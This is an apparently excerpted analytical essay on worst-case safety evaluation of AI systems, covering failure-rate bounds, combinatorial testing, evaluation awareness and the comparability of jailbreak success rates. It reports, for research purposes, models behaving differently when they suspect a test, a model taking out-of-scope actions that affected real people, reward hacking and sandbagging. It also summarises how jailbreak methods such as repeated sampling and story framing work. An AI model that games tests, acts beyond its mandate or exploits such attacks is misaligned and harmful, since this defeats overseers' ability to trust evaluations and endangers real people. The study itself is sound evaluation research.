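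There is still little evidence on alignment evaluations, which test for traits such as dishonesty and flattery. A small 2026 study of 14 models used 26 variations of each prompt and repeated the original prompt 20 times for comparison. In the flattery evaluation, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repetition did. The difference was less clear for honesty and attempts at persuasion, and no type of rewording had a consistent effect across all three evaluations. The study used only two or three base prompts per evaluation, so it could show that wording sometimes affects scores but not by how much.

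## Whether the worst result found says anything about untested conditions

One confirmed failure proves that a system can fail, but no number of passes proves that it can't. Let T be the conditions that evaluators tried, and S all the conditions the system could meet, including those in T. If a higher score means more harm, then

max over S ≥ max over T.

The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found, and it may be much worse. A worst score of 20 on a 100-point harm scale rules out a true worst case of 10, but not one of 100. This holds only if the score of 20 is accurate, so the evaluator should read the response to check for a false alarm and repeat the test to check for a fluke.

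In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes alignment as an "evidence-of-absence problem" and argues that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* likewise treats tests as proxies for situations that nobody can test exhaustively. Passing results can still put an upper bound on how often a system fails, if the evaluator chose the trials in the right way.

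### What 1,000 passes rule out

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent trials drawn at random from real use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the rate that would make this chance 5%. For n trials,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Here the bound is about 0.3%, which still permits 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

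Small samples rule out very little. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none had independent verification of their central claims. The upper bound on the share of such papers with independent verification was still 27.8%, using a slightly different formula.

The trials must also be independent. If the 1,000 trials are ten wordings of each of 100 requests, and only the request determines whether the system fails, the evaluator has in effect run 100 trials and the bound is 3%. A judge that misses failures also raises the bound. If it misses 16% of them, as the MLCommons judge did on its labelled responses, the bound for 1,000 independent trials rises from 0.3% to about 0.36%.

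The bound covers only conditions like those sampled. Suppose all 1,000 trials were in English, but 5% of real use is in other languages. The system might fail every time in those languages, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 5.3%. Most envelopes use conditions that someone picked deliberately, and for these the rule of three gives no bound on failures in real use. A low failure rate also doesn't limit how bad each failure is.

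### Failures that need a combination

An evaluator who picks the conditions has to decide which combinations to try. Suppose ten factors, such as typing errors, a long context or a faulty tool, can each be on or off. Trying every combination takes 1,024 tests. Turning on one factor at a time takes eleven, including one with everything off, but never tests two factors together.

Software testers use a compromise called a covering array. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, a two-way array includes every combination of values for any two factors and leaves the other factors free. For ten on/off factors, labelled A to J, six tests are enough:

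| Test | Factors turned on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each factor is on in three of the last five tests, and no two factors are on in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of factors is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each factor in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off, and both are off in test 1.

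NIST, the US standards agency, has done much of the research on this method. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that the failures they studied in ordinary software each depended on at most six factors, and most on only one or two. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists NIST's Advanced Combinatorial Testing System among the programs for constructing arrays.

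Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors are set a certain way. There are 960 ways to choose three of the ten factors and set each one on or off, and the six tests include only 660 of them. Twelve well-chosen tests would include all 960, but could still miss failures that depend on four factors. No array will reveal a failure caused by a factor or value that the evaluator didn't list, which is a serious limit when one of the factors is a system prompt that operators can write however they like.

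The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which is not true of language models. If a pair of factors causes a failure in 10% of replies, the evaluator would have to run the same test 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Combined changes to pictures and questions

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts miss. It tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1,500 questions about pictures. It altered the pictures in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which made 40 single changes and 400 combinations.

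In one example, Qwen2.5-VL gave the correct answer, "Black", when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained the kind of letter errors that scanners make. With both changes, it answered "Brown".

The two Qwen models show the gap between testing changes separately and together:

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions passed unaltered and under all 40 single changes | 540 | 658 |
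| Share of these that failed under at least one combination | 29% | 26% |
| Share of all their combined tests that failed | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Share that still failed somewhere after passing 25 tests at maximum strength | 14% | 11% |
| The same, after passing 100 tests with equal strengths | 8% | 7% |

More than a quarter of the questions that passed when each change was applied alone failed under some combination of changes, although the average failure rate was about half a percent. Many of these questions passed the harshest tests. The alterations were made afresh at each strength level, so a milder version could change a letter that the strongest version did not.

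Pairwise arrays did worse than starting with the strongest changes. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each change as four factors, so covering every pair of values takes 25 tests. On average, these arrays found 53% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL. With the same number of tests, running the strongest combinations first found 65% and 68%, and random choice found 43% and 44%. Many failures occurred only with particular values of all four factors, and a pairwise array includes such a combination only by chance.

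The "Black" and "Brown" question failed under just four of the 400 combinations. The chance that B randomly chosen tests include at least one of h failing combinations out of n is

1 − C(n − h, B) / C(n, B).

With n = 400, h = 4 and B = 25, this is only 23%.

In Wan and Wang's tests, the best approach was to start with the combinations that had caused the most failures in the other three models. With this order, 25 tests found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for both Qwen models, and the result held for pictures they had not used to choose the order. By contrast, in the Llama 2 results on paraphrases, models mostly didn't share their worst wordings. Blurred pictures and misspelt words may cause failures for more general reasons than fluent paraphrases do.

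Chance explains little of the gap. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, and at least 94% of the vulnerable questions failed again under one or more combinations. Faulty rewordings are also unlikely to be the cause, because the models had answered every altered question correctly with the original picture. A review of 71 failures upheld 80% of them after settling disputes over synonyms and answer format.

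These models are small and answer short questions, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier agent. But an agent has many more factors that could interact. *TestifAI* points out that earlier work on deep learning used covering arrays to create varied tests, but did not predict how combined disturbances affect a model.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This affects averages, quantiles and forecasts as much as worst-case scores, since all of them are calculated from test results. If every test condition contains signs of an evaluation, no way of combining the scores can show what the model does without those signs.

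The newest models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a pre-release alignment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, though it did not necessarily act on that possibility.

Anthropic's own November 2026 results come closer to measuring how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with such a score was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

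A reader can't use these figures to correct a test score. Suspecting a test may have made the model behave better or worse, or led it to a different choice that was equally safe. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

Surprisingly, models can behave worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test measured whether agents heed warnings they come across during a task. All six models did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

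The models' beliefs about what the test was measuring seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions planted in the task, the rate was 22.8%, perhaps because it mistook the warning for such an instruction. In a further experiment, telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct or the incorrect objective changed their success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

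The match between tests and real cases was only approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test gave some information about how they would rank there, even though its scores were too low.

This result complicates the lower-bound argument, which holds only if the tested conditions could also occur in use. If a model ignores a warning only because it thinks it is in a particular kind of test, its worst test result may be worse than anything it does for a real user.

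But models also mistake real work for tests. In Hsu and Arnesen's real cases, 4.6% to 23.5% of the time, the models voiced the belief that they were in an evaluation, so a failure that depends on this belief can still happen in real use. Such a failure can also do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

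In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that incident in simulated replications. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

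Passes are harder to interpret. If a model passes 1,000 trials but recognises 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%. This assumes the evaluator can tell which trials the model recognised as tests, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

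More realistic tests should reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model, the model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as models do in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. But OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal a test, and that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

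Redwood Research suggests measuring a model's ability to notice and game tests, and using the result to decide how far to trust an alignment assessment. AISI has begun to measure part of this ability. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models could tell evaluation scenarios from deployment ones.

### Holding out whole families of conditions

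Evaluators can check how well an envelope represents untested conditions by building it without some conditions and then testing the system on those. They should leave out whole families, such as all translations or all tool faults, because a random split leaves near-copies of the held-out conditions among those used to build the envelope, as in the check by Angell and colleagues on paraphrases.

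Wan and Wang came close to such a check by recalculating their results for every choice of families. An evaluator who used three of the five families of picture change and three of the five families of question change would run 144 of the 400 combinations. For the Qwen models, that evaluator would find about three fifths of the vulnerable questions on average, and the rest would look safe. The share found depended heavily on which families the evaluator chose.

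None of the text-only envelopes described earlier came with a full test of this kind, but the Systemic Risk Index's scores allow a rough one. The seven models listed earlier rank in nearly the same order on the rewordings as on the held-out scenarios, except that Qwen 3.7 Flash ranks third on the rewordings and fifth on the scenarios. This comparison uses average scores, and repeating it for the per-item worst case would require the score for each item.

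### Planting known faults

Planting faults in a model can show how many failures the tests missed, because whoever planted them knows what there was to find. Holding out conditions can't show this for failures that both sets of tests missed. A developer could train copies of a model to misbehave only in certain circumstances, such as when a request is in Welsh and mentions a deadline, and then give the copies to evaluators who don't know the triggers. If the evaluators found 14 of 20 such faults, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. This estimate could be too high, because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

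In December 2025, AISI published an exercise of this type, called an auditing game, that evaluated ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. No comparable exercise seems to exist for a worst-case envelope.

A weaker check is whether a method finds failures that people already know about. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed, and still treats its counts of cheating as lower-bound estimates. Anthropic searched past transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet during evaluations, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar severity.

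Finding all four incidents is only limited evidence that the search would find others like them. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the search could be missing about half of such incidents. The same partner also built the evaluations that all four came from, so the incidents may have been easy to find for the same reason.

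### Comparing predictions with larger tests and real use

Researchers have already used larger test sets to check several worst-case estimates. AutoAttack lowered nearly all the published robust accuracies it was used to check, and the extreme-value forecasts by Jones and colleagues were usually useful but occasionally far off. In both cases, researchers constructed the larger test set, so it may lack whole types of input that users will provide.

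The most direct check is to compare predictions with real use, and Williams and colleagues have done this for average failure rates. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the predictions before looking at the results from real use. Across all 20 kinds, their method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5. On the kinds of misbehaviour that a set of difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the prompts were right 54% of the time.

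However, the predictions were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds. Many rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task as intended. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

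There seems to be no similar comparison for a worst-case envelope. An evaluator could publish the worst result expected for each type of task before release, then check whether any later incident was worse. One such incident would show that the envelope was too mild, but the absence of one would prove little. OpenAI points out that monitors can miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards can hide what a model would have done without them.

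Incidents can also lose their value as a check. When OpenAI's auditing agents find a new kind of failure, the company confirms it and builds a fixed test from it. This improves the next set of tests, but once evaluators have added a failure to an envelope, they can no longer use it to test whether the envelope would have predicted it.

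## When worst-case scores can be compared, and whether they change decisions

Suppose one system has a worst-case harm rate of 60% and another has 30%, but evaluators made 100 attempts at each request on the first system and ten on the second. The extra attempts could explain the whole difference, so we can't conclude from these scores alone that the second system is safer.

### Success rates as estimates

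Chouldechova and colleagues compare this problem with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. These figures would not show that the new drug is better if its patients had been followed for two years and the others for three. Adding patients would reduce the random error in both figures, but they would still measure survival over different periods.

An attack success rate describes the test results and also estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds. To define that chance, evaluators have to specify what counts as success, which population of requests they are interested in, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to combine several attempts at one request.

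On this account, a comparison of two rates is sound if the quantities behind them are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

### One attempt against the best of 392

A jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B in tests reported by its developers, compared with 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adjusted a string of characters attached to the request over 500 steps, and the developers then sampled one response per request.

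Generation Exploitation keeps the request fixed and varies the sampling settings, such as the temperature. Its developers drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG's 31% estimates the chance that a single response succeeds, while Generation Exploitation's 89% roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 does. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of succeeding, the request would count as a success 98% of the time. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, for example by using 392 of the 500 strings it had built along the way.

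Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. The success rate with one response per request stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate with the best of 49 responses rose with temperature.

The two results are consistent because temperature changed how successes were spread across requests. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests, but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly more. In an extreme case, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% with either one response or 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance, the rate is still 20% with one response but almost 100% with 49.

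Repeating a request without any jailbreak was itself a strong attack on Llama 2 7B. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks on this model, allowing about 50 tries per request. The best one succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others on less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same 160 requests with no jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and found at least one success on 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a jailbreak that scores 60% with 50 tries may be less effective than sending the plain request 50 times.

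### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues calculate the effect of repeated attempts on an unchanged system, using a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 400.

They warn that this formula applies to a single request, not to an average over many. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average is again 1%, but only 42% of requests will succeed within 90 attempts and 50% within 400. A reader therefore can't work out the 400-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate alone, or the reverse.

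Changing the number of attempts each attack gets can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, an open model. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave DeepInception five responses per request and the rewriting attack a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

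The second comparison is closer to equal because both attacks were limited to five responses per request. But the rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of responses can't explain the whole reversal. The rewriting attack also still made extra calls to the model to rewrite prompts and check for refusals, which don't count toward the limit.

### When the same test measures different things

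Two evaluators can use the same number of attempts and still make an invalid comparison if some of the requests are not harmful. One of the "adult content" requests in the set by Chu and colleagues asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten political requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly violate it in seven, and not violate it in two. Scoring each request by its worst case would make this problem worse, because a helpful model is likely to answer a harmless request in at least one wording.

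Judge error also matters more when it differs between systems. Suppose two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge misses 24% of harmful responses and flags 16% of safe ones, so the measured harmful rate is 46%. On the second, the judge misses 10% and flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal that its errors caused this gap.

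Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. A model may score worse on hate speech than on adult content because the hate speech questions were harder. If evaluators had drawn both sets of requests from real use, the comparison would at least show how often each failure occurs in real use. Most benchmarks aren't built this way, so the category with the worst score may only be the one with the hardest questions.

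Identical test procedures don't guarantee that scores can be compared, and they aren't always necessary. A benchmark that was valid last year isn't valid for a new model trained on its questions. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different questions in English and French, but the results can still be compared if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

### What a report needs to state

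The examples above determine what readers need before they can compare two worst-case scores.

| Information | Why a comparison depends on it |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Each added condition can only raise a worst-case harm rate |
| Attempts per condition | A 1% chance becomes 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 400 |
| Budget | Equal numbers of responses can hide unequal searches, rewriting calls and stopping rules |
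| Judge | Its version, instructions and threshold affect the rate, and its errors may differ between systems |
| Order of aggregation | Taking the worst before averaging gives a different quantity from averaging first |
| Fixed or adapted conditions | A search aimed at one system finds more of that system's failures |

The order of aggregation is easy to get wrong because researchers use the same name for different rules. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. The paper on GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak, uses it for the success rate of the single best prompt template. When the four items in the first section's table are scored for harm, the per-item worst case is 75% and the worst-condition score is 25%. If both numbers were labelled "Top-1", a reader would think the system had changed.

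How a list of attacks was made affects whether two systems' worst-case scores on it can be compared. If evaluators searched for attacks on system A and then ran the same list on system B, B will probably look safer than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the list without using either system, or by running the same search with the same budget against each one. The second design measures what a given attacker would find, and it is fair even though the two systems face different prompts.

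Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting a baseline in which the unaltered request gets as many responses as the attack does, and a curve of success against the number of attempts. The curve would show whether the ranking of two systems changes as an attacker keeps trying. They advise saving every prompt and response in order, together with the decisions that stopped a search.

A full score matrix and a record of repeated attempts are probably the most useful things an evaluator can publish. With them, a reader can calculate an average, a worst-condition score or a per-item worst case, and can reduce the larger of two budgets to match the smaller. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

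### Cases where the summary changed little

Several teams have checked on their own results whether a worst-case score leads to a different conclusion from an average, though such checks can only partly answer the question.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it unrelated questions about ordinary pictures. A judge model scored three responses to each question from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse behaviour, and the researchers kept the highest. In their main configuration, these worst scores averaged 70.7, while the scores for all three responses averaged 55.2.

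The conclusions were the same whether the scores were averages or the worst of three. Misbehaviour increased with the number of parameters that training could adjust, and it was more severe on questions with pictures than on text alone. With the worst of three, the scores were 70.7 for pictures and 41.2 for text. But the two rules can't be mixed, because comparing the average for pictures with the worst of three for text would shrink the gap from about 30 points to 14.

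*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on harmful requests in Korean that combined text and pictures. It takes the worst case over judges rather than test conditions. Two models graded each response, and the main results count a response as harmful if either judge flagged it. Counting only responses that both judges flagged cut the average harm rate from 30.9% to 13.8% on requests about Korean culture and from 37.9% to 19.2% on more general ones.

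Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the rule affects the scale and not the order of the models is too strong for the general requests. Their rank correlations imply that requiring agreement reversed 16 of the 66 pairs of models on those requests, compared with five on the cultural requests. The most and least vulnerable models stayed the same under every rule. Most of the others were already close together, since eight of the 12 models had harm rates between 35% and 45% on the general requests.

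The same benchmark also allows a comparison over real test conditions. It presents each cultural request in a plain form and in ten jailbreaks, and gives separate rates for four models:

| Model | All forms of the request | Worst form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 14.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 23.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 28.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.6% | 74.2% |

The four models' harm rates rise by 14 to 26 points, but their order doesn't change. The same jailbreak, which presents the request as a programming task, is the worst form for all four.

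*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. It scores each model on basic operations such as finding a passage, applied tasks such as answering questions about code, and a set of broader tests. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three category scores, which gives extra weight to low scores. For category scores of 90, 90 and 30, the ordinary mean is 70, the harmonic mean is 54 and the minimum is 30.

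Replacing the harmonic mean with the minimum left most of the ranking intact. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.945, but one model moved seven places and about 31 of the 325 pairs of models changed order. When the test included inputs of up to a million tokens, the correlation was 0.988 and no model moved more than two places. The ordinary mean gave nearly the same ranking as the harmonic mean at both lengths. However, this minimum is a mild worst case because it is the lowest of three category averages, not the worst result on an individual question.

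### A case where scores collapsed

*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in conversations, shows a much larger effect. One of its tests, Multi-IF, checks whether a model keeps following instructions as a conversation continues. Each conversation has several replies, and each reply may have several instructions to follow, so an evaluator can take the average or the minimum score across the instructions for a reply, and again across the replies in a conversation.

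| Model | Average at both levels | Average within replies, minimum over replies | Minimum at both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 81.7% | 68.6% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5 | 52.6% | 25.9% | 7.1% |

The strictest rule gives credit only if the model follows every instruction in every reply. GLM-5 did so in about one conversation in 14, although it followed roughly half of the instructions. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B scored highest under this rule, at 55.4% and 55.8%. Under the most lenient rule, which keeps the best result at both levels, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GLM-5 scored 95.1%.

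A fall of this size is normal when a minimum covers many separate checks, so GLM-5's 7.1% is not surprising. If a conversation has six independent checks, a model that passes each one 90% of the time will pass all six 53% of the time, and a model that passes each one 53% of the time will pass all six only 2% of the time.

GLM-5's score may also be too low. The model ran in a mode that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the evaluators limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. If the limit cut off some replies, taking the minimum would have failed every conversation that contained one.

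Although scores fell sharply, the toolkit's developers describe the ranking of the models as relatively stable, with some local changes. In this group of studies, the summary therefore affected how good the models looked much more than which one looked best.

### When the order changes

A simple condition determines whether two systems swap places. Suppose A has a better average than B. Each loses some points when the evaluator switches from the average to the worst case. B overtakes A only if

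A's loss − B's loss > A's average − B's average.

In the Multi-IF test, Qwen3-Max started 29 points ahead of GLM-5. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-Max lost 34 points and GLM-5 lost 46, so the gap widened. In the Systemic Risk Index, Llama 3.1 8B started 0.1 points ahead of Qwen 3.7 Flash but lost 13.6 points more, so it ended up behind.

Rankings are therefore most reliable when the systems' averages are far apart or their losses are similar. Similar losses are more likely when one condition is the worst for every system, as the programming jailbreak was. They are less likely when the systems fail under different conditions, or when one fails rarely on many items and another fails often on a few. A very small difference in losses can reverse the order of systems with nearly equal averages, as happened with the general requests in KSAFE-MM and among image classifiers ranked at different perturbation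 budgets.

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two very different systems is better can often use either the average or the worst-case score. The choice matters much more when a decision depends on the level of the score. Gulati and Raval's instructions to their judge describe a score in the fifties as significant misalignment and one in the seventies as severe misalignment with harmful output. One model averaged 55.2 but had a worst-of-three score of 70.7, so whether it met a limit of 60 would depend on which score was used.

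### Regulation and system cards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't specify whether providers should report an average or a worst case. Its safety and security chapter calls for providers of the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and for evaluators to try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous capability as likely misusers could. It lists rerunning evaluations under different conditions as an example of rigorous practice.

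If an attacker can realistically try 100 times, the success rate for one attempt understates what that attacker can do. The worst case over 100 attempts is closer to what the code's rule about misuse requires, but it doesn't measure how severe the harm would be or how likely anyone is to try.

Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, include both kinds of result. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives the share of responses without unsafe content on fixed sets of prompts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic published success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

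The three figures together are more informative than any one alone. If every target had the same 4.7% chance per attempt and the attempts were independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 was much lower, so some targets must have been far more resistant than others. A developer who published only the 4.7% figure would have hidden the effect of repeated attempts, and a reader who extrapolated from it would have overestimated that effect.

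### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Evaluators sometimes take a minimum over different qualities instead of test conditions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the independence of audits of AI agents this way. An audit gets three grades, each from 0 to 3, and its overall grade is the lowest of them. The first depends on who controls and pays the auditor. The second depends on how many technical components, such as the underlying model, an AI auditor shares with the system it checks. The third depends on who could have altered the evidence without being caught.

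An audit with grades of 3, 3 and 0 would average 2, the same as an audit with 2 in everything, but its minimum is 0. The argument for using the minimum is that a strength in one area can't fix a weakness in another. For example, if the auditor and the agent use the same model, they may have the same blind spots, and paying the auditor from an independent source doesn't remove them.

Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much either. Suppose the shared components cause the agent and all such auditors to miss 10% of faults. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from reliability engineering, adding more of these auditors can't reduce the share of missed faults below 10%, but a single auditor built on different components might. Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare the minimum with four other rules, but this comparison is a calculation within the model, so evidence that low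 grades predict missed faults would have to come from real audits.

The minimum suits this case because any one of the three weaknesses could defeat the audit. It is less suitable when strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. For example, a developer might accept slightly slower replies from a model in exchange for better accuracy, and grading the model by the lower of its speed and accuracy scores would ignore that trade-off.

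Ghanem and Al-Bander leave how much the evidence covers out of the grade. A record can be impossible to forge and still describe only the first part of a file, so they ask auditors to state the coverage next to the grade. A worst-case score likewise needs the list of tested conditions stated next to it.

### What a threshold can justify

Suppose a regulator blocks any system that gives a harmful response to more than 5% of requests in the worst case. A system with a 0.1% chance of failing per attempt, on every request, should pass if the evaluator makes 51 attempts at each request and fail with 52. A limit on a worst-case score is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the number of attempts. That number should be chosen for a reason, such as how many attempts an attacker could make before the provider closed the account.

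Even a well-specified limit leaves out most of what determines harm. For a given period of use,

expected harm = sum over conditions of (uses × chance of failure × harm per failure).

A worst-condition score gives only the largest chance of failure, not how often that condition occurs or how serious the failure is. Suppose two systems each fail 20% of the time under their worst condition. Any limit on the score alone would treat them the same. The first system's worst condition occurs once in 100,000 uses and the failure is a rude reply, so a million uses would lead to about two rude replies. The second system's worst condition occurs once in 100 uses and the failure is a wrong dose of medicine, so a million uses would lead to about 2,000 wrong doses.

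Even without data on severity and exposure, a threshold can justify further investigation. If a new version of a model has a clearly higher worst-case harm rate than the old one on the same test, the developer has good reason to delay the release and read the failures. The score can also justify a narrow restriction, such as telling operators to avoid a system prompt that raises the harm rate. It can't justify calling a system safe enough to release, because the test may not include the conditions that cause harm.

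A model can meet a limit on harmful responses by refusing more requests. On the cultural requests in KSAFE-MM, HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest harm rate, at 10.4%, but it refused 51% of the requests. A.X 4.0 VL Light refused 2% and had a harm rate of 43%. Kim and colleagues found that models that refused often on their benchmark also tended to refuse safe requests on another. A decision based on the harm rate alone would not account for these unnecessary refusals.

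A worst-case threshold is most useful when a single failure would be catastrophic and attackers have the means and motive to look for it. How often the condition usually occurs then matters little, because the attackers will choose it. One confirmed failure can justify withholding a system or adding a safeguard, but the evaluator still has to judge how severe the failure would be and who will attack, using information other than the score.
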